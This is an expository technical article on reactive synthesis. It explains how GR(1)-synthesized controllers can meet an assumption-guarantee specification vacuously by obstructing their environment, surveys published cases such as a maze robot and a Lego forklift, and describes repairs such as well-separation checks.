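# Synthesized controllers that meet their specification by making the environment's assumptions fail

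## How a controller can be correct by making its assumptions false

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification of its behaviour. The controller runs indefinitely and exchanges signals with its environment, which is everything it interacts with, including users, other components and physical surroundings. Examples are a circuit that shares out access to a memory bus, or a program that steers a robot through a building. The engineer states the required behaviour as a formula instead of writing control code. An algorithm then either produces a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, or reports that no such controller exists.

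Few useful controllers can succeed in every environment, so the formula normally has two parts, assumptions about the environment (A) and guarantees the controller must meet (G). The standard criterion of correctness is the implication A → G. This implication is true whenever A is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making A false. Synthesis tools do return such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the example of a robot that blocks another robot's path in a small maze. They write that these controllers satisfy the letter of the specification but not its intent. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), who synthesize supervisors for robots and a quadcopter, write in *Realizability Is Not Enough* that the tension between formal correctness and what the designer wanted remains "a recognized hazard".

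### The synthesis game

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. According to Finkbeiner's lecture notes *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between the environment and the controller, which both set yes-or-no variables. In each round, the environment sets the inputs, then the controller sees them and sets the outputs. The rounds never stop, so each play of the game produces an infinite sequence of settings, called a run. The controller wins if the run satisfies the specification.

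A strategy is a rule that fixes the controller's output for every finite history of inputs. It is a winning strategy if it wins whatever inputs arrive, and a specification is realizable if a winning strategy exists. For the specifications considered here, finite memory always suffices, so an algorithm can output the strategy as a finite-state machine. *SemML* (2025), which describes a synthesis tool, gives a small example in which the controller must issue a grant in exactly those rounds that directly follow a request. One bit of memory is enough. If the grant had to come one round before the request, the specification would be unrealizable because the controller would have to predict its inputs.

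Although the environment is usually not adversarial, the algorithm treats it as an opposing player in a game, because a controller that can handle the worst sequence of inputs can handle all of them.

The algorithm's only criterion is that the controller wins. Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter that must answer every request from two clients and never serve both at once. One machine keeps track of who has asked, while a simpler one ignores the requests and alternates between the clients for ever. Both win, and nothing in the specification favours the first.

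### Formulas about infinite runs

Most of the literature writes specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Five of them are enough for what follows:

- always p: p holds now and in every later round;
- eventually p: p holds now or in some later round;
- next p: p holds in the following round;
- infinitely often p: however long the run has lasted, p will hold again (this is "always eventually p");
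- p weak-until q: p holds in every round before the first one in which q holds, and if q never holds, p holds for ever.

Papers abbreviate these to G, F, X, GF and W. Spelled out, they leave the letter G free for the guarantees.

The two basic kinds of properties of runs are safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two grants at once. Any run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens or keeps happening, such as a request arriving infinitely often. Every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. An observer can therefore detect a safety violation as it occurs but can never detect a liveness violation, because the missing event might still happen.

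The worst-case computation needed to synthesize a controller from an arbitrary LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) made synthesis practical for a fragment of LTL called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its core is a condition of the form "if p₁, …, pₘ each hold infinitely often, then q₁, …, qₙ each hold infinitely often", to which the engineer can add conditions on the initial state and safety conditions on every step. For a system with N states, their algorithm needs on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, and they used it to synthesize an arbiter for an industrial on-chip bus. According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for engineers, GR(1) can express most of the well-known LTL specification patterns. For instance, an engineer can express "every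 request eventually gets a grant" by adding a bit that records whether a request is waiting and requiring that bit to be off infinitely often.

The implication is thus part of the definition of GR(1), with assumptions on the left and guarantees on the right.

### Why specifications carry assumptions

A specification without assumptions about the environment is often impossible to meet. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, describe such a case, which they met while specifying hardware. In their simplified version, the environment sends requests and cancel signals, and the controller issues grants. Every request must receive a grant in some later round, and no grant may directly follow a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment sends a cancel signal in every round, the controller can never grant a request, so no controller can meet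 the specification.

The remedy is to assume something about cancel. Assuming that cancel never occurs makes the specification realizable, but a controller synthesized under that assumption would ignore the signal. Assuming that cancel is absent infinitely often also works and leaves the environment more freedom, although it still restricts the environment when nobody is waiting for a grant. Chatterjee and colleagues consider several other assumptions and conclude that a weakest, or most desirable, assumption is hard even to define.

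A specification with an assumption is naturally read as a conditional requirement that if the environment behaves as expected, the controller must too. The implication A → G requires only this. The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format, a notation for exchanging synthesis problems, builds in the same implication. As *Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes it for language models that attempt such problems, the format has separate sections for assumptions and guarantees and combines them into an implication.

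Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, lay out what this reading amounts to. A run can fall into any of four cases, and only one of them counts against the controller:

| | A fails | A holds |
|---|---|---|
| G fails | success | failure |
| G holds | success | success |

The three successes have equal value. The troublesome runs are those in the top left cell, which satisfy A → G only because A is false. This is called vacuous satisfaction.

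Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with two signals. The controller must keep its output *out* on until an input *in* arrives, and *in* must eventually arrive. No controller can ensure this, because the environment may never send *in*. Adding the assumption "eventually *in*" fixes the specification as intended. Adding "eventually *out*" instead also makes it realizable, but for a bad reason. The controller can leave *out* off forever, which makes the assumption false, so the specification is satisfied trivially.

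The problem is that the controller's actions determine whether the assumption holds. Many assumptions cannot be falsified this way. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) give the example of a floor plan: if the robot is in Room 1 and moves, it will next be in Room 1 or Room 4. As long as the environment works as described, nothing the robot does can make that false. They object that an agent that falsifies its own assumption loses its model of the world without necessarily reaching its goal.

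### Requests and grants

A designer would probably notice an assumption about the controller's own output. The problem is harder to notice in the request and grant example of Bloem and colleagues, because its assumptions seem to describe only an ordinary, well-behaved client. The client is the environment and controls the request signal r. The controller controls the grant signal g.

- First assumption: infinitely often r. Requests keep coming.
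- Second assumption: always (r → next (not r weak-until g)). After a request, the client does not ask again before a grant.
- Guarantee: always (r → eventually g). Every request gets a grant.

Suppose a controller never grants anything and the client sends its first request in round 5. From round 6 on, the second assumption forbids a new request until a grant arrives, which never happens. If the client obeys, it sends no more requests and the first assumption fails. If it sends another request, the second assumption fails. If the client never sends a request at all, the first assumption also fails. These cases cover every run, so A is false and A → G is true on every run. The controller is therefore formally correct, although it leaves every request unanswered.

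A controller that issues a grant in the round after each request is also correct. It lets the client meet both assumptions forever, and it answers every request. The implication does not distinguish between the two controllers.

The assumptions in this specification entail the guarantee by themselves. Suppose both assumptions hold on some run and a request arrives. Requests recur, so another must follow. The second assumption rules out another request before a grant, so a grant must come. The assumption about polite clients therefore also assumes that somebody serves them. The failure cell of the table is empty, so every controller passes, even one that issues grants at random.

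This makes the example an extreme case, but vacuous satisfaction also occurs in less extreme ones. In another version from the same paper, the guarantee requires a grant in the very next round. A controller can fail this version, for example by granting two rounds late to a client that waits, but the controller that never grants still passes under the plain implication. Under the stricter reading of the implication that GR(1) tools use, the controller that never grants fails this version but passes when grants are due only eventually.

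### Who made the assumption fail

The environment can make A false on its own. For example, the client may stop sending requests after round 100, even though the controller has answered all of them promptly and would have answered more. The implication was a sensible choice for such cases, since a controller should not fail its specification because of conditions it did not create.

The controller that never grants differs because it leaves the client no way to satisfy A after the first request.

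A controller can also make A unsatisfiable and still meet its guarantees. Bloem and colleagues compare synthesis to a coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, then injures one to escape the promise. Such a coach might still win the match. Similarly, the request and grant specification allows a controller that grants the first request in the round it arrives, issues no more grants until the client sends another request, and grants that request and all later ones one round late. Every request gets a grant, so G holds on every run. But the second assumption counts only grants that come after the round of the request. After its first request, the client must therefore wait for another grant before requesting again, and the controller will not issue one until the client does, so A fails on every run.

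That controller is contrived, and it didn't need to obstruct the environment. In other specifications the guarantees may conflict with the assumptions, which makes obstruction harder to condemn. Bloem and colleagues report a criterion that D'Ippolito and co-workers proposed in 2013 for distinguishing the two cases. A "best effort" controller may make A unattainable after some history only if no controller that achieves G could have kept A attainable after that history. The coach who injures a player and wins fails this test if an honest win was available, and so does the late-granting controller. D'Ippolito's group also defined a stronger property, under which a controller never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions.

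The implication cannot capture any of these distinctions because it is evaluated on one run at a time. For example, the run with no requests and no grants can occur with both the controller that never grants and the controller that answers each request in the next round. Under the second controller the client could have complied but did not, while under the first it had no way to comply. This difference depends on what the controller would have done on other inputs, which the run does not show.

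### Four aims for a synthesized controller

Bloem and colleagues consider correctness in the sense of A → G a natural but "very incomplete" account of what people want from a system. They propose four aims, and the implication ensures only the first, "Be Correct!", which requires the system to fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.

"Don't be Lazy!" concerns assumptions that have already failed. It gives the example of a flight control system that is correct on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If even one plane too many arrives, A → G is satisfied from then on, whatever the system does, so it may stop serving planes altogether. It would be far better to ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly to all of them, but A → G does not favour either option over serving none.

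"Never Give Up!" addresses specifications whose guarantees no controller can force but a favourable environment might allow. Suppose the specification requires that, infinitely often, an output o is on and an input i is on in the following round. The controller cannot control i, but it can keep the specification achievable by switching o on as often as possible, since leaving o off would guarantee failure. Standard synthesis would report this specification as unrealizable and produce no controller.

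The controller that never grants violates the remaining aim, "Cooperate!", which is to allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions if possible. To express this aim, Bloem and colleagues change the values in the four-case table. A run scores 1 if A and G both hold, 0.75 if only G holds, 0.25 if only A holds, and 0 if both fail. Only the order of these values matters, and it differs sharply from the standard one. The implication counts a run with a single request that never gets an answer as a full success, but here that run scores 0, below the one case that the implication counts as failure.

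Whether that order is right depends on what the environment is. Bloem and colleagues accept that a designer who regards the environment as a pure adversary may want the controller to force a violation of the assumptions. But they are mainly concerned with large systems that engineers build module by module. Each module's environment is the rest of the system, and the assumptions about it summarize what the other modules are supposed to do. A module that forces a violation makes other modules malfunction, so the whole system is incorrect even though that module satisfies its own specification.

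## Documented cases and why synthesis tools produce them

Bloem and colleagues wrote their request and grant example by hand to show what the implication permits. A specification that permits a bad controller usually permits good ones too, so the example does not prove that a tool would return the bad one. The evidence that tools do return bad controllers comes from a few published cases, mostly about robots that share a space with something else that moves.

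### A robot in a small maze

Majumdar and colleagues give the clearest case, which uses a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. A robot starts in the lower right cell and an obstacle in the lower left. In each round the obstacle moves first and the robot second, and each can stay in place or move one step into a free cell.

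The controller steers the robot, which must visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often. Every trip between them crosses the middle column, so an obstacle that stayed there would make the task impossible. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle visits the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often. An obstacle that keeps travelling between those two cells must keep leaving the middle column, so the specification is realizable.

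The intended strategy is to take turns. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower middle cell. It waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right cell, then goes up and across to the upper left. The return trip works the same way, and both the robot and the obstacle reach their goals repeatedly.

Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, a widely used GR(1) synthesis tool, and it returned a different strategy. If the obstacle stays in the lower left cell at the start, the robot moves to the lower middle cell and never leaves. That cell is the only exit from the lower left, so the obstacle can never reach the upper right. If the obstacle sets off, the robot waits until the obstacle is in the upper row, as in the intended strategy, but then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever, which keeps the obstacle from returning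 to that goal. The robot never visits the upper left cell in either case. Both A and G fail, so the implication is true and the run satisfies the specification.

GR(1) tools read the implication more strictly, but this does not help here. The stricter reading forbids a controller from violating a safety guarantee while the environment still satisfies its safety assumptions, but the robot in the maze never makes an illegal move and fails only liveness guarantees.

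### Other controllers that tools returned

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, obtained a similar result with slugs on a larger map. Their robot must patrol between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid while an obstacle, which could stand for a person or another robot, moves around. When the two are next to each other, neither may move towards the other. This rule prevents collisions but still lets them block each other's way, so the specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two stay adjacent for a long time.

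The paper plots the robot's moves when the obstacle is in the lower left corner. Unless the robot is already very close to its goal, it works towards trapping the obstacle there. A trapped obstacle cannot move away, so the assumption fails and the robot never has to finish its patrol. Ehlers and colleagues also ran slugs on a 32-by-32 maze, but they report only running time and memory use for it, so that test doesn't show how the controller behaved.

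The appendix to the same paper describes a failure of a second tool, part of the jtlv verification framework. In the tiny specification it was given, the controller sets two output bits and must have both on infinitely often. The controller can do this by stepping through a cycle of four settings, which also lets the environment keep its assumptions. The tool instead returned a controller that leaves both bits off for two rounds in a row, which forces the environment to violate a safety assumption.

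This small example is informative because jtlv has options that ought to prevent the blocking. The user can rank three aims: reaching the current goal, getting closer to it, and taking a step that does not satisfy the environment's current liveness goal. Ehlers and colleagues tried all six orders, and every one produced the blocking controller, including the order that puts the controller's own goal first and obstruction last.

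### The Lego forklift

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, ran into the problem while trying to build a working robot controller. The researchers above were studying the problem and chose specifications that would exhibit it. To learn what difficulties a software engineer would meet when using GR(1) synthesis, Maoz and Ringert built a Lego forklift with four sensors and three motors. They wrote a specification that required it to keep delivering cargo between stations, generated code from the synthesized controller, and ran the code on the robot.

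An early version of the specification contained two assumptions about the sensor that detects stations:

- While the forklift is stopped, the sensor's reading does not change.
- If the forklift drives forward, it will eventually leave the station.

Both assumptions plausibly describe a station sensor, but together they let the controller avoid its task. When the forklift was at a station, it drove forward. If the sensor still reported the station in the next step, the forklift stopped forever. Under the first assumption, the reading then had to stay at "station", so the second assumption could never come true and the controller no longer had to deliver anything.

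In the laboratory, a forklift sometimes stopped for no visible reason and did not start again. To find out why, Maoz and Ringert had their tool label every transition of the controller with the reason for including it. A transition could satisfy a liveness condition, bring the controller closer to satisfying one, or prevent the environment from satisfying one of its own liveness conditions. The labels showed that the forklift stopped in order to obstruct the environment. Because this controller had only 80 states, they could find the assumption that led to this behaviour and rewrite it. Their final controllers, with about 2,900 and 3,400 states, were too large to inspect manually.

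Some of the forklift's other failures look similar but have a different cause. In a later variant, the sensor once reported a station where there was none. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading correctly showed no station. This change in the reading while the forklift was stopped violated the first assumption, and the forklift then kept stopping in an endless loop. The faulty sensor broke the assumption, and the controller did nothing useful afterwards, which is the laziness that Bloem and colleagues warn about.

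The forklift is also the documented case closest to a deployed system. It was a physical machine, but it ran in a laboratory experiment. None of the cases described here comes from a product or an installation in regular use.

### Examples that no tool produced

Other well-known examples show only that such controllers are possible. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, discuss what they call anomalous controllers. They work with event-based models, in which the controller and the environment perform named actions instead of setting signals in every round. In their small example, the environment is assumed to perform an action *a* infinitely often, and the controller must perform two actions, *g1* and *g2*, infinitely often. They compare three controllers:

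- C1 begins with an action after which *a* never occurs, so it never has to perform *g1* or *g2*.
- C2 begins with a different action and then performs *g1* and *g2* alternately, each time after an *a*.
- C3 can begin either way. It does its job after one opening and makes *a* impossible after the other.

All three solve the synthesis problem as stated. D'Ippolito and colleagues consider C1 plainly unsatisfactory and C3 arguably so, but they present both as possible solutions, not as output of their tool.

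In a more realistic example from the same paper, a robot arm carries two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. The specification assumes that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, D'Ippolito and colleagues let each finished product return to the input tray as a raw one. They point out that the supply of raw products therefore depends on the arm, and that an arm that does nothing would satisfy the specification. Yet the controller they print for a reduced version of the factory processes both types in turn, which shows that a loophole in a specification does not always lead to a controller that uses it.

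*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) likewise reports a loophole rather than a controller. In the two-robot specification it analyzes, the controlled robot can move from some positions so that the other robot inevitably gets stuck.

Two further examples are thought experiments. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) imagine a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's and guarantees that the total has little jitter. It can do this only if the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the stabilizer's forces. A stabilizer could therefore add forces that provoke the pilot into erratic inputs, and so no longer be required to stabilize the flight. The other thought experiment is the coach who injures a player. In a footnote, Bloem and colleagues mention two real football coaches who attacked their own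 players, but add that both most likely had other motives.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* states that experience shows synthesized systems "tend to" work towards violating their assumptions, and Majumdar and colleagues write that tools such as slugs regularly produce strategies that do this. Both statements come from people who build and use synthesis tools, but neither includes a count, so it is hard to say how often tools return such controllers.

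A specification is well-separated if the controller cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found that a lack of well-separation was a common problem. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) still described it as a known quality issue in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*. These findings show that specifications commonly allow a controller to force a violation but, as the factory example illustrates, not how often synthesized controllers do so.

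### How a GR(1) solver finds winning states

Tools choose blocking strategies because of how they solve the game. A GR(1) solver works on a graph whose states record the current situation and whose turn it is. In the simplest case, with one assumption and one guarantee, let F_A be the set of states that the environment must visit infinitely often and F_G the set that the controller must visit infinitely often. The controller wins a run that visits F_G infinitely often or F_A only finitely often.

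The basic operation is the controllable predecessor. For any set of states P, Pre(P) contains the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state is in P:

- If it is the controller's turn, at least one available move must lead into P.
- If it is the environment's turn, every available move must lead into P.

Majumdar and colleagues give the standard formula for the set of states from which the controller can win:

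νZ. μY. νX. (F_G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ ((Q ∖ F_A) ∩ Pre(X))

The symbols ν and μ stand for computations that the solver repeats until the set of states stops changing. For ν, it starts with all states and removes those that fail the condition. For μ, it starts with the empty set and adds states. The formula nests three of these computations, so the solver recomputes Y for each new value of Z, and X for each new value of Y.

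The three terms joined by ∪ describe three ways in which a state can be good for the controller:

- F_G ∩ Pre(Z): the state is a goal state, and the controller can continue to another winning state.
- Pre(Y): the controller can force the run into a state that the solver has already found to be closer to the goal.
- (Q ∖ F_A) ∩ Pre(X): the state is outside F_A, and the controller can keep the run within X.

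The last term covers waiting, which every solver has to allow. The robot in the maze has to wait for the obstacle to clear the middle column. If the obstacle never does, the assumption fails and the controller still wins.

The set Y grows in rounds, and a state's rank is the round in which it first enters Y. The solver builds the controller from these ranks. Roughly, the controller moves to a lower-ranked state whenever it can and otherwise waits at its current rank. This keeps it from wandering forever without reaching its goal.

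### Why winning and blocking get the same rank

Majumdar and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a game graph of ten states, q0 to q9, in which q4 is the only goal state. At q1, the controller can move to q2. There the environment chooses between moving to q4 and moving to q3, from which the run returns to q2. The environment could alternate between q2 and q3 forever, but this would violate its assumption because neither state is in F_A. An environment that keeps its assumption must eventually move to q4, so q2 leads to the intended kind of win.

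No path leads from q8 to q4, but the controller can still win from q8 by keeping the run outside F_A forever, which makes the assumption fail.

In the first round, Z contains every state, and Y, the set of states already found to be closer to the goal, is empty. X also starts with every state. After one pass, it contains the goal state q4 and all states outside F_A. The solver then removes every state from which the controller cannot keep the run inside X, except goal states. It keeps q2 because both possible next states, q3 and q4, are in X. It also keeps q8 because the controller can stay outside F_A from there. Both states enter Y in this round, so both have rank 1.

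The solver correctly finds that the controller can win from q2 and from q8, but the ranks do not show how it wins, so a strategy built from them does not favor q2. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that strategies built from this ranking cannot reliably avoid winning by falsifying the assumption, and they add a fourth nested computation to separate the two kinds of state.

Ehlers and colleagues reach the same diagnosis using the example of a door. The specification assumes that the door is open infinitely often, but also that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. The door will eventually open if the robot waits elsewhere in the room but never if it waits just inside, and the formula treats both as waiting.

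This also explains the strategy in the maze. Suppose the obstacle has just reached the upper middle cell and the robot is still in the lower right. The robot can move to the lower middle cell, where it blocks the obstacle's way down, and then to the lower left, where it can stay. The obstacle never returns to the lower left cell, so the position counts as a waiting position in the first round. The solver lets the controller wait on any one of several assumptions, so the robot needs to block only one of the obstacle's two goals.

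### Why blocking can come first

Blocking can even get a better rank than the intended win in states where the controller can leave the environment without a legal move. Pre requires every available move of the environment to lead into P. If there are no available moves, this condition is vacuously true even if P is empty, just as A → G is true when A is false. The solver therefore adds these states to Y in the first round, however far they are from the goal.

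In the jtlv example, the controller can block the environment in fewer steps than it needs to reach its goal. The solver finds the blocking route first and ranks the starting position accordingly. When the tool extracts the controller, it considers only moves to positions with a lower rank, and from the starting position all of those moves lead towards blocking. The user's priorities make no difference because blocking and the goal are never both available as options. Ehlers and colleagues kept the blocking moves out of the computation rather than changing the extraction step, because the proof that extracted controllers are correct depends on preferring positions that the solver found early.

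The number of steps would also explain the patrol robot's behaviour. Positions that trap the obstacle and positions next to the goal both get low ranks, so the robot heads for whichever it can reach sooner. It completes its trip only when it is already close to the goal.

Blocking controllers can be smaller as well as quicker to succeed. C1, the anomalous controller of D'Ippolito and colleagues, has two states. C2 needs five, partly because it has to remember whether *g1* or *g2* comes next. In the maze, the diagram of the strategy from slugs has five nodes, while the diagram of the intended strategy has ten. Size does not explain why the blocking controllers were chosen in these cases, since the ranks measure progress in the game, not controller size. But a tool that also minimizes its output could make the problem worse. Bloem and colleagues raise this possibility for an arbiter that assumes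 its two clients never send requests at the same time. If the clients send simultaneous requests even once, the implication allows the arbiter to ignore all later requests, and a tool that looks for the smallest circuit may produce an arbiter that does so.

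## The view that the assumptions should be repaired

One response to blocking controllers is to keep the specification A → G and correct the assumptions A. The implication has a simple meaning, which is that the guarantees hold on every run on which the assumptions hold. This is true whether the environment is hostile, helpful or indifferent, so the engineer doesn't need to model its goals. The implication is also a single formula in a language that engineers already use, and there is a fast synthesis algorithm for GR(1). A stricter criterion would still have to include the implication.

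Another argument for repair is that an assumption is a claim that the environment will behave a certain way whatever the controller does, so a controller that makes it false shows that the claim was wrong. The forklift that stopped forever at a station showed that the assumption about leaving the station was untrue of the real robot, and Maoz and Ringert rewrote the assumption. If their tool had avoided the obstruction, the untrue assumption might have stayed in the specification unnoticed.

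D'Ippolito and colleagues take a similar position, drawn from requirements engineering. That field separates descriptions of how the world behaves from prescriptions of what a system should achieve. It also holds that whoever is responsible for a property must be able to bring it about by their own actions. On this account, the environment is responsible for the assumptions, so an assumption that it can meet only with the controller's help is a mistake in the specification, and anomalous controllers are a symptom of that mistake.

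### What GR(1) tools already exclude

Under the plain implication, a controller may break any guarantee now if it can make an assumption fail later, but GR(1) tools restrict this. Bloem and colleagues describe a strict reading, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Klein and Pnueli examined the difference between the two readings in 2010. According to Conner and colleagues, slugs uses the strict reading, so a later failure of a liveness assumption does not excuse an earlier breach of a safety guarantee.

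The request and grant specification shows where the strict reading helps. It assumes that requests recur and that the client never repeats a request before a grant. Suppose each grant is due in the round after its request, which makes the guarantee a safety property. If the client sends a request in round 5 and then stays silent, a controller that never grants breaks its guarantee in round 6. The client has broken no safety assumption by then, because it has not repeated its request. It may later break the assumption that requests recur, but that is a liveness failure, which no finite part of the run can establish, so the controller still loses under the strict reading.

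Now suppose that the grant is due eventually, and the same client stays silent after round 5. The controller has not broken its guarantee at any round, because a grant could still come in the next one. Only the condition on the whole infinite run remains, and the controller that never grants meets it, as it does under the plain implication, because the client cannot satisfy both assumptions.

Some contradictions that go undetected under the plain implication make a specification unrealizable under the strict reading. Suppose the version with grants due in the next round also had a guarantee that forbids all grants. Under the plain implication, this specification is realizable, because never granting makes A false on every run. Under the strict reading, it is unrealizable, because after a request in round 5 the controller would have to both grant and not grant in round 6, even though the client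 has done nothing wrong.

A deadline can therefore sometimes close the loophole. "Every request gets a grant within ten rounds" is a safety guarantee, and a controller that withholds grants breaks it ten rounds after the first request. This works only if the controller can meet the deadline. The robot in the maze may have to wait any number of rounds for the obstacle to move, so its task must remain a liveness guarantee.

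### Checking for well-separation

The term "well-separated", for specifications whose assumptions the controller cannot force the environment to violate, comes from Klein and Pnueli. An engineer can check for this property with the ordinary synthesis algorithm, as Conner and colleagues describe. The check keeps the assumptions but replaces everything on the controller's side:

- The controller has no initial conditions to meet.
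- It has no safety guarantees to keep.
- Its only liveness guarantee is "false", which no run can satisfy.

The controller can win this altered game only by making the assumptions fail. If it can win from a state that a legal interaction can reach, the original specification is not well-separated.

Some tools can give more than a yes or no answer. The tool used by Conner and colleagues reports whether the environment can avoid the trap by its choice of starting state, and whether the forced violation concerns an initial condition, a safety assumption or a liveness assumption. The tools described in *Spectra* can compute a strategy that shows how the controller forces the violation, and can highlight a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem.

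In the request and grant specification, the core contains both assumptions. The controller cannot falsify either one alone, because the client can satisfy "requests recur" by sending requests and the ban on repeated requests by staying silent. An engineer who reviewed the assumptions one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each looks like a harmless statement about the client.

Maoz and Ringert implemented the check, the strategies and the cores, and extended them to specification patterns and formulas about the past. On the 79 specifications they checked, the tools efficiently identified a lack of well-separation and its causes. Gorenstein and colleagues later added heuristics that detect the problem faster. The problem was found to be common, which supports checking specifications but also suggests that engineers find such assumptions natural to write. A rule against them would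 then require frequent rewriting.

The check can also raise false alarms. It removes the controller's safety guarantees, and without them a controller can withhold grants and make the assumptions fail. The check therefore flags the version of the request and grant specification in which grants are due in the next round. Under the strict reading, however, the real controller has to answer each request in the next round for as long as the client keeps the safety assumption. The client can then satisfy both assumptions, so the specification is harmless in a tool that uses the strict reading.

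Conner and colleagues treat the result as a diagnosis. A lack of well-separation does not stop their software from turning a strategy into an executable controller, but the software does stop if a separate audit confirms a defect such as a deadlock or a trap from which the goal is unreachable.

### Assumptions that the environment can meet by itself

D'Ippolito and colleagues propose a related condition called assumption compatibility. The assumptions are compatible with a model of the environment if the controller has no strategy for falsifying them from any state of the model. Their test also replaces the controller's liveness goal with "false", but it keeps the safety goal. The specification therefore still passes if the controller could falsify the assumptions only by violating its safety goal.

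If the assumptions pass, every controller that solves the synthesis problem is both best-effort and assumption-preserving. A best-effort controller blocks the environment only when success requires it, and an assumption-preserving controller never blocks it. The engineer gets both properties without changing the synthesis algorithm.

The anomalous controllers C1 and C3 show how being best-effort differs from being assumption-preserving. C1 is not best-effort, because C2 succeeds while keeping the assumed action *a* possible. C3 is best-effort even though one of its two openings makes *a* impossible. Before the opening, C3 can still choose the one that keeps *a* possible. After the other opening, no successful controller could let *a* recur, so none does better than C3. But the environment could have gone on performing *a* after that opening if C3 had not prevented it, so C3 is not assumption-preserving.

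Bloem and colleagues call assumption compatibility "rather strong". The factory example already fails it, because the supply of raw products depends on the robot arm returning finished ones. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest the better assumption that whenever the arm places a product in the output tray, the environment eventually puts it back in the input tray. An idle arm does not make this assumption false, so the arm can no longer avoid its task by doing nothing.

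Read literally, the new assumption does not require a first delivery. If every product starts outside the factory and none ever arrives, the assumption holds but the arm has nothing to process, and no controller can meet the guarantee. The engineer also has to assume that each product arrives once at the start.

### Repairing the request and grant specification

A similar change repairs the request and grant specification, although the repair given here does not come from the literature. The original specification assumes that requests recur, but a client cannot send another request while it is waiting for a grant. The assumption therefore requires the client to do something that the controller can prevent by withholding the grant.

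Let w be a signal that is on whenever the client is still waiting, meaning that an earlier request has had no grant since the round in which it arrived. The repaired specification changes only the first assumption:

- First assumption: infinitely often (r or w). Again and again, there is a request or one is still unanswered.
- Second assumption: always (r → next (not r weak-until g)), as before.
- Guarantee: always (r → eventually g), as before.

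The controller that never grants fails the specification on a run where the client sends a request in round 5 and then stays silent, as the second assumption requires. From round 6 on, w is on in every round, so the first assumption also holds. A is therefore true on this run, but G is false because the request never gets a grant.

No other controller can force a violation either, because the client can send a request whenever it is not waiting for a grant and stay silent otherwise. It then never repeats a request too early. If grants keep coming, it sends infinitely many requests. If they stop, it waits forever and w stays on. The first assumption holds in both cases. The client can adopt this rule after any history in which it has not already broken the second assumption, so the repaired specification is well-separated.

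In the repaired specification, a grant in the same round as the request satisfies the guarantee, but only later grants count for the second assumption and w. A controller could therefore grant the first request at once and never grant again. The client would wait forever for a second grant, yet both A and G would hold. Changing the guarantee to always (r → next eventually g) removes this mismatch.

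The same kind of repair works for the maze, which needs only one assumption: infinitely often, the obstacle is in the lower left cell or the robot is in its way. The walls leave exactly one route between any two cells, so "in its way" means that the robot is in the lower left cell or on the obstacle's route to it. A robot that parks there now makes the assumption true, so it still has to finish its trips. The robot cannot make the assumption false, because an obstacle that heads for the lower left cell whenever the route is clear will either arrive or be repeatedly blocked by the robot.

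The robot can also still do its job. It waits in the lower right cell until the obstacle is in the lower left, then crosses the middle column to the upper left. On the way back, it moves to the upper middle cell while the obstacle is in the lower left, waits there until the obstacle returns to the lower left, and then goes down. Neither waiting position is in the obstacle's way.

This repair works because the maze has six cells and no alternative routes. On a larger map, the engineer would need a much more complicated description of when the robot is in the way. The specification would then contain a model of how the robot and obstacle interact, and a mistake in that model could create another loophole.

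### Assumptions as sets of strategies

In *Synthesis under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) propose redefining an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. A strategy fixes the environment's inputs for every finite history of the controller's outputs. A controller achieves its goal under the assumption if it does so against every strategy in the set.

An engineer can still write the assumption as an LTL formula. The formula then stands for all the environment strategies that make it true whatever the controller does. If no such strategy exists, the formula is not an assumption. Checking whether one exists is the synthesis problem with the roles reversed, since the environment has to realize the formula.

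Requiring the set to be nonempty excludes the most obvious mistakes. If the controller sets the signal *out*, no environment strategy can guarantee "eventually *out*". The original request and grant assumptions also fail this requirement, because no client can satisfy both against a controller that never grants. The original maze assumptions fail it too, because the robot can block one of the obstacle's two goals. But the floor plan that limits where a robot can go from Room 1 meets it.

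Aminof and colleagues write that their definition means the problem of falsified assumptions is "completely avoided". This is correct when the environment's strategy is in the set, because every strategy in the set satisfies the formula against every controller. But the real environment may follow a strategy outside the set.

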